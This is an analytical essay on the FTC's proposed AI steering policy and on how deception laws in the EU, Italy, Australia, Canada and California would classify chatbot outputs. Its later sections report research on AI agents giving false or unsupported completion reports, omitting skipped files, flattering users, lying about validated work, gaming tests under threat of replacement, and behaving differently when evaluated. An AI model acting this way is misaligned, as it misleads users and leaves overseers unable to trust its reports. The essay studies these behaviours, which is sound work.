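That makes the rule harder to enforce and, to some extent, rewards ignorance. A company that never looks into what its training encourages will have fewer records of a deliberate choice. Consumers lose just as much when an error is accidental. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, is sympathetic to the FTC's aims and agrees that the integrity of AI systems is a matter of consumer protection. But its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the agency has overlooked a significant source of the problem by concentrating on deliberate manipulation and misrepresented capabilities.

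### What counts as accurate

Many critics reject the idea that a company can "suppress" a model's accuracy, since this seems to assume that the model was accurate before the company interfered. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that models have no naturally accurate state. A model that has only learned to predict text reproduces the patterns in its training data, true or false. Developers have to make it more reliable through further training and instructions, so by the FTC's definition they would be steering it whatever training and instructions they chose.

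Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaign for free expression and digital rights, agree in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). They accept that a tool for medical diagnosis can be accurate, because doctors can check its results against known cases, and that a single fact in a chatbot's answer can be right or wrong. But they find it incoherent to call a whole language model accurate. They compare this to asking whether a search engine's ranking of pages is accurate, when there is no single correct list of results.

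The FTC could reply that it can judge deception without comparing the system to an untouched model. It can check the answer about the car seat against the crash-test record. For steering, it can compare what the company trained the system to do with what users reasonably thought it was for. Both comparisons are possible even if developers have shaped every part of the model.

That reply is convincing for questions with a checkable answer, but people also ask chatbots about their marriages, their faith and how to write a persuasive essay. Sayyed points out that good systems could give many different answers to such questions, and the 1983 policy generally leaves opinions alone for this reason. He would limit the FTC to things it can verify, such as whether a system followed an instruction the company said it would, or consulted the sources it claimed to.

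The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC wrongly treats every attempt to remove discrimination from a system as making it less accurate. Correcting bias can also make a system more accurate. For example, an employer may train hiring software on its managers' past decisions, and if those managers undervalued women, the software will too. Correcting this could make the software better at finding good employees, so the employer would get more of what it expected when it bought the software.

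The exemptions raise a question of consistency. When a chatbot refuses a request on undisclosed safety grounds, the company has steered it away from the user's objective, just as it does when it alters an answer for the sake of equality. Sayyed thinks the FTC should require disclosure in both cases or in neither, unless it can show that users expect one and not the other. The FTC hasn't offered evidence of that, though it might be easy to get, since safety refusals are visible and familiar, while users can't usually tell that someone has altered a factual answer.

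### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate speech, especially when officials favour one viewpoint over another. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that developers exercise editorial judgment when they choose a model's training data, objectives and intended behaviour. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The Court also said it was "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression. The groups argue that users have rights too, because the First Amendment protects receiving information as well as providing it.

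The groups ask us to imagine an agency applying the same policy to newspapers. It announces that newspapers have implicitly promised to report the truth, and that any newspaper with an undisclosed ideological objective must change its editorial practices or carry a permanent disclaimer that satisfies the agency. Most Americans would recognise this as censorship.

The analogy is strong but doesn't cover every kind of steering. If a newspaper secretly took a manufacturer's money to praise a car seat in its news pages, the FTC could already act under its policy on advertisements that look like news. The selling assistant is quite similar to that newspaper. The FTC's main example, a developer with a political agenda, is closer to a newspaper with a political agenda, so it is one of the hardest for the FTC to defend.

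The FTC's choice of examples also hurts its case. The agency warns about "equity", "historical injustices" and efforts to avoid discriminatory results, all of which Americans associate with the political left. Public Knowledge and its partners conclude that the FTC has marked one side of a political debate as disfavoured. They add that a later administration could use the same power against models whose answers on climate science or vaccines it disliked. The terms are so vague that developers might change their models just to avoid an investigation, even if the FTC never brought a case.

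Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to answer that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. The agency routinely does this when it challenges false advertising. The answer is much stronger if the FTC judges a company's claims about its chatbot than if it treats each output as the company's own statement, because then it would be ruling on the truth of answers about history and politics. But the FTC can't avoid the outputs entirely. To prove that a company distorted its system's answers, it has to say what undistorted answers would have looked like, and it can do so without taking sides only when the facts are fairly plain.

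The law is also less settled than either side suggests. *Moody* was not about AI, and Justice Barrett wrote separately that it is unclear whether a person has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to a language model. Sayyed notes that the government can require advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, so the FTC could probably require a company to describe plainly what it designed its system to do. The FTC would have a much weaker legal case for making the company describe that design as putting "ideology" ahead of users.

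TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, points to a limit that the FTC has accepted before. When the agency banned certain kinds of impersonation in 2024, it left out those that had no bearing on a commercial transaction, such as political ones. The FTC could argue that the transaction here is the sale of the chatbot itself. That argument works for a paying subscriber but is somewhat harder to apply to someone who asks a free chatbot about history.

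### Colorado's law and the limits of the FTC's authority

The FTC's main example of outside pressure to steer is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original version required companies to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts, meaning worse results for a protected group even without intent to discriminate. Colorado revised the law in May 2026, but the FTC thinks the revised version could still make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from how customers use their products. A company that sells hiring software might alter its recommendations to avoid liability. The FTC would regard employers who buy the software as deceived if the company doesn't tell them about the change.

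The FTC therefore concludes that federal law may override, or preempt, the state's law. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* quotes the FTC's reasoning that a state law requiring an AI firm to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

Sayyed thinks the FTC's own advice on disclosure removes the conflict. The software company can obey both laws by altering its recommendations as Colorado requires and telling employers that it has done so. Arnold & Porter suggest a possible answer, that courts sometimes strike down a state law for obstructing the purpose of a federal one, even if a company could comply with both. The FTC might argue that Colorado pushes companies into changes that are hard to describe fully to users. But this would show only that disclosure is a burden, which Sayyed doesn't think is enough.

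EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, goes further in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). It argues that obeying a state law against harmful AI can't be deceptive, and that a company that ignores such a law is more likely to violate Section 5. The first claim is too broad, because a company could obey Colorado's law and still lie to its customers about how its software works. Sayyed accepts that compliance with state law would be no defence. EPIC makes a stronger point when it notes that Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and didn't pass one. It sees the FTC's statement as an attempt to get the same result without legislation.

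A court would have to adopt the theory of preemption even if it were correct. Section 5 does not expressly preempt any state law, as TechFreedom had told the FTC in March, and a policy statement binds no one outside the agency. Under *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), courts give little weight to an agency's views on preemption if it announced them without formal rulemaking. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), they also interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency that enforces them. To create a binding rule about deceptive steering, the FTC would have to follow the slower procedure Congress set for consumer protection rules, which includes advance notice, hearings and judicial review.

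That procedure would also force the agency to collect evidence it doesn't yet have. According to Sayyed, its support for the idea that companies secretly train models to distort facts is a single Fox News report about remarks by an Anthropic employee. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner found only one real enforcement case among the draft's examples, and it concerned a company that had exaggerated how well its AI could replace customer service staff. The FTC can order AI companies to hand over information under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. Sayyed suggests that it use this power to find out what they promise, what consumers expect and whether the steering happens. If the agency found that a company had secretly trained a chatbot to misstate checkable facts, it could sue under the 1983 test without finishing the policy statement.

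## Other laws that judge AI systems by their effect

Congress left "deceptive" undefined in Section 5, but recent laws and bills on online services often specify whether a company must act on purpose or whether the effect is enough. Brenncke (2023) quotes several examples in *Regulating Dark Patterns*. The EU's Digital Services Act covers website designs that impair people's ability to make informed choices "either on purpose or in effect". California's privacy law refers only to a design's "substantial effect". A bill introduced in Congress in 2019 and again in 2023 would have covered designs with the "purpose or substantial effect" of impairing choice.

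Other laws apply more directly to chatbots than these texts, none of which was written mainly with chatbots in mind. Some of those laws are much older, and most also don't require intent.

### Europe's average consumer

The nearest European equivalent of Section 5 is *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under Article 6, a commercial practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation "deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer", even when the facts are correct. In either case, it must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a decision about the product that they would not otherwise have made. These conditions closely resemble the FTC's tests of net impression and materiality.

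Article 6 of the European Union directive does not mention what the trader knew. The general ban in Article 5 does require a practice to be contrary to "professional diligence", but the EU's Court of Justice held in *CHS Tour Services* (2013) that a practice that is misleading under Article 6 is unfair whether or not the trader was diligent. In that case, an Austrian travel agency had advertised exclusive rights to certain hotels because the hotels had promised it exclusivity, but the hotels had broken their promise. The agency was in much the same position as the misinformed shopping assistant, which repeats a manufacturer's error about a car seat.

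The average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", with social, cultural and linguistic factors taken into account. The European Commission explains in guidelines on the EU's AI Act that a court uses its own judgement to decide how a typical consumer would react, and doesn't need proof that a practice would mislead a particular percentage of people. The Commission does encourage courts to consult behavioural research.

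This could make European law less protective than the FTC's rule on significant minorities. In the *Benrus Watch* case, 14% of consumers were enough. If a European court decided that the typical consumer would have understood the price tickets, it could have ignored those 14%. But if they belonged to a group that the seller was targeting, the court would consider the average member of that group.

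In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. So although the word "circumspect" also seems to help a chatbot company that has warned its users about mistakes, the company could not simply assume that a reasonable person would have stopped to consider the warning. If someone asked a chatbot about paracetamol and believed the wrong dose, a court could look at how people use such answers, and the evidence that they tend to follow them would count against the company.

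A retailer is clearly engaged in a commercial practice when its chatbot describes its goods. It is less clear whether the developer of a general-purpose chatbot is engaged in one when the chatbot answers a question about someone else's product. The directive covers conduct connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and the developer's product is the chatbot. The question of who is making the claim in a chatbot's answer therefore arises in Europe too.

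### Deceptive techniques under the AI Act

The AI Act's outright bans on some uses of AI have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. One ban, Article 5(1)(a), covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, which means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so causing them to decide differently. The result must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

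The European Commission reads the word "purposefully" as applying only to manipulative techniques, though it could also apply to deceptive ones. It takes a deceptive technique to mean presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. No human has to intend the deception. The Commission notes that a system may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance at the task its developers set. This fairly describes the selling assistant, which the retailer rewarded for sales.

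The ban requires significant harm, which excludes most everyday sales talk. If the assistant persuaded someone to buy a mediocre toaster, the ban would not apply, although the claim could still break consumer law. The car seat is different because a child could be badly injured in it. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, since a violation can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

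The guidelines treat hallucinations more leniently. A system that "incidentally" presents false information may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has properly informed users about its limitations, built in safeguards to reduce such errors, and neither intended nor deployed it for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. The FTC's proposed exemption has no comparable list of precautions.

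The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that is meant to help people live healthily but encourages some of them to exercise excessively without rest or water. Despite the provider's good intentions, the ban would apply if users could reasonably be expected to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, and if the provider had not taken suitable steps to prevent it. Article 5(1)(a) does not mention such steps, so the guidelines have in practice added something close to a test of reasonable care.

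That test is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Its developer may not have designed it for medical use but knows that people ask it about paracetamol. The guidelines don't settle whether this counts as deploying the chatbot in health care. If it does, few popular chatbots could rely on the exception.

The ban may suit personalised replies better than ordinary consumer law does. Authorities should normally consider the average individual in the group affected, but the Commission allows them to consider a specific person instead when a system has tailored its influence to that person. A court may disagree, because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges.

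### The proposal to require intent

While the EU was still negotiating the Act, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed a definition of AI deception that would have brought the Act much closer to a speaker-centred criterion. It defined deception as "an intentional act" by a system to create a false or misleading impression about its goals, capabilities, operations or effects. The system would also have to aim to distort a user's understanding, preferences or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm.

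They adopted a behavioural account of intent, which does not require a machine to have a human-like mind. Under this account, a system aims for an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome when it happens, predicts that its action will lead to it, and stands to benefit. In one of their examples, developers used human feedback to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a ball. The arm learned to place its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

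The researchers wanted to separate systematic manipulation from harm that a system causes by chance. This is a sensible aim, but an authority would find it hard to show whether the selling assistant predicts that its false answer will produce a sale or has merely acquired a habit that happened to earn rewards in training. It is much easier to establish that the assistant could have told the truth and that a sale was completed.

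Parliament's draft of June 2023 referred to "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour. The final Act kept both alternatives and left deception undefined. In its guidelines, the European Commission later used another of the researchers' examples, a system that recognises when it is being evaluated and suspends its undesired behaviour during the evaluation. The researchers would have had to establish intent before calling this deceptive, but an authority applying the guidelines could focus on what the system does and whether serious harm is likely to follow.

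### DeepSeek's warnings

In April 2025, the Italian competition authority (AGCM, 2025), which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It alleged that they had not adequately told users that the chatbot could hallucinate, producing inaccurate, misleading or invented information.

The AGCM's theory was that people need to know about hallucinations to choose sensibly between DeepSeek and its competitors, according to a summary by AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator. Without that information, they would choose while wrongly believing that they could fully rely on DeepSeek's answers. The AGCM regarded this choice as a commercial decision. AGCOM reports that the AGCM took the same view in a later case against a service called NOVA AI, even where users paid nothing. The theory doesn't require any particular answer to be false, or anyone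 at DeepSeek to want to mislead users.

DeepSeek replied that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations, and that it was already working to reduce them. It also pointed to two existing notices. The one under the box where users type read "Generated by AI, for reference only", and a similar one appeared inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine. Both were in English, even for people who wrote in Italian.

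The companies then offered commitments, which the AGCM made binding on 16 December 2025:

- a permanent notice in Italian below the chat box, telling users always to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies, with a similar notice on the registration page
- a further notice inside answers on sensitive subjects, including medical, legal and financial ones
- an Italian translation of the full terms of use, including the part on hallucinations
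- technical work to reduce hallucinations, through better training data, further training and access to current information from authoritative sources

DeepSeek had 90 days to carry these out. The AGCM closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law, and published the decision in its bulletin on 5 January 2026, as reported in Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). If DeepSeek breaks its commitments, the AGCM can reopen the case and impose a fine of €10,000 to €10 million.

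The AGCM thought the notices were enough to answer its complaint and treated the technical work as a welcome addition. It said the new wording was clearer because it included the word "always" and referred explicitly to inaccuracies, but it cited no test of what users would believe after reading it. The new notices are better than "for reference only" in a foreign language, but like other general warnings, they don't identify which answers users should doubt.

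A general warning is a reasonable remedy for the false belief that a chatbot is always reliable, but a much weaker one for a specific false belief, such as that an adult can safely take 6 grams of paracetamol. The AGCM's case was about the first kind of belief, so it provides little support for treating a notice as a defence when a chatbot causes the second kind.

AGCOM had meanwhile claimed jurisdiction, arguing that DeepSeek works like a search engine and so fell under the Digital Services Act. To show how DeepSeek differs from a search engine, the AGCM typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into both Google and DeepSeek. Google listed results about a song of that name by the singer Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. The AGCM concluded that DeepSeek was not simply a search engine, and that consumer law would apply in any case.

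The AGCM has since closed similar cases against the French company Mistral and the operator of NOVA AI, again accepting commitments without finding an infringement. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), the operator also agreed to make clear that NOVA AI only gives access to other companies' chatbots and doesn't combine or process their answers. Because all three companies settled, no Italian decision yet establishes that an inadequate warning about hallucinations is unlawful.

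### Honest mistakes in Australia and Canada

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce, and a business can break it even if it acts honestly and reasonably. When conduct is aimed at the public, courts consider its likely effect on ordinary or reasonable members of the group addressed.

The government asked whether this rule was still suitable for AI. Some respondents worried that businesses, especially small ones, would avoid AI if they were liable for hallucinations they could not prevent. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) rejected this argument, concluding that hallucination "does not warrant a re-examination of this prohibition". A business that chooses to use a system has to make sure it is fit for the job. Under this rule, the retailer would be liable for all three versions of the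 shopping assistant.

The rule may seem harsh on a small shop that buys a chatbot from a large supplier and cannot check how it works. The Treasury's answer is to let the shop recover its losses from the supplier. Suppose the shop pays $1,000 a month for a customer-service chatbot that misleads its customers. The shop is liable to them, but Australian law also treats it as a consumer of the chatbot, because the purchase is below a $100,000 limit. If the fault means that the chatbot was not fit for its purpose, the shop can claim against the supplier, the company best placed to fix the problem, without having to show what the supplier intended. In practice, a small shop might struggle to prove its claim, or suing the supplier might cost more than the shop would recover.

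Courts have already applied the law to software that produces misleading results. The Treasury cites Trivago, a hotel-comparison website that had to pay penalties in 2022. Its algorithm gave prominence to offers partly according to how much booking sites paid Trivago, while consumers thought they were seeing the best deals. The court could treat this fairly simple form of steering as ordinary misleading conduct.

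It is harder to judge whether an omission is misleading. In the Treasury's example, a shop's chatbot recommends appliances from the shop's own range without mentioning that a competitor sells one for less. This isn't necessarily misleading, but it may be if the shop has let customers expect the chatbot to compare prices everywhere. Customers also cannot reasonably expect a business to disclose information it doesn't have. But if a model has learned about a failed crash test from its training data and nobody at the retailer knows about it, it is unclear whether the retailer has that information.

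The review led to no major change in the law. The Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), a ministerial statement, promised consultation on "a handful of minor changes" to clarify businesses' obligations.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result on different legal grounds in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't allow applications after travel, as another page of its website explained, and it refused to pay him.

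Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found this remarkable because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the page the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

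Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. This was a claim for negligent misrepresentation, the kind of careless misstatement that Lord Herschell refused to treat as fraud in *Derry v Peek*. Such a claim doesn't require dishonesty, but unlike Section 18 it requires carelessness. The claimant must also have reasonably relied on the false statement and lost something as a result. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might escape liability for a rare hallucination in a negligence case and still be liable under Section 18. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts.

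### Mistaking a machine for a person

Some laws address only the false belief that one is talking to a human. A 2018 California law forbids using a bot "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" and deceive them in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Enforcing it requires proving what the person using the bot intended.

SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, which offer users friendship or emotional support, drops this requirement. If a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human, its operator must clearly notify users that it is not, even if the operator didn't intend to mislead them. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial even when a reasonable person wouldn't be misled, and by default it must remind the child at least every three hours during a continuing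 conversation. People injured by a violation can sue.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. California requires notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the system is human. The two rules therefore differ for a chatbot whose users are mostly unsure whether it is human. Article 50 requires disclosure because their uncertainty shows that the chatbot's nature is not obvious, while California's rule does not, because people who are unsure have not been misled.

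Neither rule does much about what the chatbot then tells them. A user who knows she is talking to a machine may still believe its answer about paracetamol. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a chatbot that discloses it is a machine can still fall under the ban on deceptive techniques.

American states can address other false beliefs through their general consumer laws, which typically let the attorney general seek court orders and civil penalties (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, *Algorithmic UDAP*, 2025). In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of states wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and warned that failing to introduce better safeguards could break their states' laws. They were concerned about what chatbots tell people, especially children and vulnerable users, as well as how companies advertise them. The letter is not a ruling, so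 the companies can still dispute whether a chatbot's flattery or false answer is a deceptive practice by its developer.

| Regime | Mental element | Audience | Are outputs themselves covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | None for misleading actions | Average consumer, or average member of a targeted group | Yes, if connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product |
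| EU: AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | None required for deceptive techniques; an objective or an effect is enough | Average individual in the group affected, or sometimes a specific person | Yes, if significant harm is reasonably likely; the Commission's guidelines may exclude incidental hallucinations |
| EU: AI Act, Article 50(1) | None | Reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person | Only as to whether the user is dealing with AI |
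| Italy: theory of the DeepSeek case | None | Consumers choosing a chatbot | Not directly; the case concerned warnings about them |
| Australia: Section 18 | None | Ordinary or reasonable members of the group addressed | Yes, in trade or commerce |
| Canada: negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | Lack of reasonable care | The person who reasonably relied on the statement | Yes |
| California: 2018 bot law | Intent to mislead | The person the bot communicates with | Only as to the bot's artificial identity |
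| California: SB 243, notice to adults | None | Reasonable person using the chatbot | Only as to whether the chatbot seems human |
| US states: general consumer statutes | Usually none for an order to stop | Varies, but often the reasonable consumer | Unsettled for general-purpose chatbots |

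## Which model outputs would change label

Most of these laws let an authority act on a false answer without finding out what the chatbot believed. If researchers scored outputs the same way, some outputs they now treat as errors would count as deceptive, and some they now treat as lies would not.

In this comparison, an output is deceptive under the speaker-centred criterion if it contradicts the model's elicited belief, or if there is other evidence that the model was trying to mislead someone. The effect standard applies the FTC's three-part test, including materiality, to the output itself. The law also requires that the conduct occur in commerce and that a company be responsible for it, but those requirements only limit what a regulator can pursue.

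| Output | Speaker-centred criterion | Effect standard | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident hallucination on a material point | Not deceptive | Deceptive | The effect standard ignores what the model knew |
| True but selective answer | Usually not deceptive | Deceptive if the silence creates a false impression | Net impression |
| False completion report, with no sign that the agent knew | Not deceptive | Deceptive | The claim has no reasonable basis |
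| Flattering agreement with a false belief | Deceptive only if the model's neutral answer differs | Deceptive if the point is material | Likely effect on the user |
| Lie too implausible to believe | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Likely effect on the user |
| Lie on a trivial point | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Materiality |
| Lie to a program or test harness | Deceptive | Not deceptive until it reaches a person | Audience |
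| Scheme that stays in private reasoning | Deceptive if researchers score the reasoning | Not deceptive | No representation |
| Role-play or fiction the user asked for | Disputed | Not deceptive while the user takes it as fiction | Net impression |
| Companion chatbot's claim of feeling | Disputed | Depends on how literally users take it | Meaning and reasonable basis |
| False answer with a clear warning | Deceptive if the model's neutral answer differs | Depends on what users believe after the warning | Net impression |

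### Outputs that would gain the label

Hallucinations about products are the simplest example of outputs that would change label. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches for electronics based on Amazon product descriptions. A third model, GPT-4o, compared each pitch with its description and found misrepresentations in 0.9% of Qwen3-8B's pitches and 2.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's. After El and Zou trained both models on the pitches that simulated customers preferred, the rates rose to as much as 1.4% and 2.6%.

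El and Zou did not test what the models believed, so a speaker-centred researcher could not call any of these claims lies. The models had been given the correct descriptions, which looks suspicious, but a model can also garble a text it has just received. If a pitch wrongly calls a pair of headphones waterproof, the shopper ends up with the same false belief whether the model lied or garbled the description. The claim is express and probably concerns a central feature of the product. *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, a legal text, says the FTC presumes both kinds of claim to be material, so the effect standard would count this one as deceptive.

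The false claims may not explain why the products sold. In El and Zou's study, participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch over another in 520 of 925 comparisons, but GPT-4o had found nothing false in more than 97% of that model's pitches. That wouldn't change the verdict, because a false claim can be likely to affect buyers even if it adds little to total sales. But a hallucinated middle name for a minor poet would usually remain an error under both rules, because it affects nobody's choices.

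Selective answers are harder to judge because every sentence in them may be true. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and explain how they had scoped the review. The files were small enough for each model to process in full. The researchers checked the log of each run to see which files' contents had reached the model. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the model had missed at least one file entirely.

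In 213 of those runs, the agent neither claimed to have read everything nor mentioned the gap. Its findings on the files it had opened may have been accurate. MASK's rules don't cover omissions, and philosophers would call the report a palter only if the agent meant to mislead. But the report is a half-truth, because someone who orders a security audit and receives a list of problems will probably assume that the auditor looked at all the code, especially after asking about the scope.

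In its 1983 statement, the FTC accepts that it can only sometimes presume that an omission will give consumers a false belief. That presumption would probably apply to a commissioned review, but probably not to a chatbot that recommends one restaurant without mentioning the one next door, unless the chatbot has promised a complete comparison.

The unread files could also matter. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. That figure doesn't cover agents that simply didn't mention the files they skipped, but a programmer who doesn't know about a gap has equally little reason to look for what the agent missed.

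### False reports of finished work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a programmer who asked an agent to fix missing tables in a database. The agent added some code and reported that this "ensures tables exist". The programmer restarted the server, got the same errors and complained. The agent looked again and found that its new routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

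Nothing in this account shows that the agent knew about the fault when it reported success, so under the speaker-centred criterion the report was a mistake. Under the effect standard it was deceptive, because it was likely to convince the programmer that the problem was solved and so affect what they did next.

A report about tests can mislead even if it is literally true. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents. One agent, OpenCode, reported that its only test passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests used to check it. OpenCode's own test may well have passed, but a programmer would still take the report as a sign that the code worked.

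Sometimes the model did run a test, but on an earlier version. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required results in both development cases. But the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The final version might have worked, but the model had no evidence that it did.

The FTC requires a reasonable basis for objective claims, which covers an AI agent's reports on its work. Yang and colleagues use a similar rule. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's work records contradict it or don't fully support it, though they note that an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%) from real programming sessions. Some of these claims probably made no difference to the programmer, so not all of them would count as deceptive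 under the effect standard.

When the claim does matter, resolving the problem can take substantial time and effort. In a separate set of cases, in which users challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of the agent's working time. These averages don't include false reports that nobody challenged, which leave the faulty code in place.

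An agent may not know what it has done, even though the record of its actions is part of the text it is processing, because a model doesn't reliably use everything in that text. Smyth and colleagues point out that researchers judge hallucination against a source text or general knowledge instead of such a record. They avoid the question of what the agent knows by asking only whether it did the work it reported. A speaker-centred researcher would have to ask the agent neutrally which files it had opened. If it listed them correctly after falsely claiming to have read them all, the claim would count as deceptive under both rules.

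The direction of the errors is weaker evidence. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. This might mean that training had rewarded the appearance of success, but it is also much harder to be wrong when reporting that work is unfinished.

People can disagree about the label even when belief is not in question. One agent in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Codex CLI, began its message by saying it had implemented both functions, then added that its tests failed because a package was missing. The study counts this as an overclaim because of the opening. Under the net-impression rule, the verdict would depend on whether programmers usually read as far as the correction. They probably would in a three-line message, but might not in a three-page report.

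### Flattery

Some flattering answers are already deceptive under a speaker-centred criterion. Wu and colleagues give an invented example in which a model correctly answers that Intel developed the first commercial microprocessor, but names AMD when the user says they have always been loyal to AMD. They classify this as deception because the model contradicts its own neutral answer. If the model named AMD both times, they would call it a hallucination.

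The second version would gain the label "deceptive" under an effect standard if the point were material. Suppose a user writes, "I take 6 grams of paracetamol a day and I've always been fine, so that's safe, isn't it?" The chatbot agrees, and it would have given the same wrong figure to anyone. It did not create her false belief, but its agreement could easily stop her from checking the packet. A rule that ignored this effect would leave out many of the people who most need a correct answer. Chisholm and Feehan's definition of deception covers the case because it includes causing someone to keep a false belief.

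Nor can a company assume that users will discount flattery, since the participants in the experiment by Shi and colleagues often missed it.

The AMD answer could change label in the opposite direction, from deceptive to not deceptive. Few people make decisions based on who developed the first microprocessor, so the answer would probably not be deceptive under the effect standard, even if the model had learned the correct one. That would change if a shopping assistant gave the answer while recommending AMD's processors because of the company's history.

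### Outputs that would lose the label

Under the effect standard, a lie is not deceptive if nobody believes it. In *AgentSWE*, Qwen3.6 said that the web-research agent it had built was complete and validated, and that all its citations resolved. One round earlier, the model had received a report from a judge that had found no matching citations. This is quite good evidence of a lie, although a researcher would still want to ask the model neutrally what the judge had found. A person who had read the same report would hardly believe the claim, so it would not be deceptive for that reader.

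Someone who had seen only Qwen3.6's description might well believe it. Few lies are likely to lose the "deceptive" label for being unconvincing, because even a clumsy lie may mislead a significant minority of reasonable people.

Lies about trivial matters would lose the label more often. Wu and colleagues, for example, use puzzles about invented people, and even a deliberately false answer to one would not affect what anyone buys or does. A company could therefore easily rebut the presumption that an express claim is material. Rebutting it would be harder if a chatbot falsely claimed to have read a student's essay twice before commenting on it, since the student might trust the comments more.

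Many tests of AI agents involve no consumer. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as goal-directed behaviour in which an agent misrepresents the situation through false or misleading statements or actions. It tested nine models on 1,532 tasks in simulated workplaces, each in a neutral version and one with an inducement, such as a threat of replacement or a gap in supervision. In the coding tasks, it looked for agents that manipulated the tests to make their work appear successful. Claude Sonnet 5 was deceptive in 22.2% of the neutral coding tasks and 68.1% of those with an inducement.

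If an agent alters a test so that a checking program accepts faulty code, the effect standard doesn't apply, however deliberate the trick was, because the only audience is a program, which can't be a reasonable consumer. The standard can apply to a false report addressed to a simulated hospital manager. No real manager reads the report, but researchers can ask whether it would be likely to mislead one. If the standard didn't allow this substitution, researchers couldn't find deception in any laboratory test.

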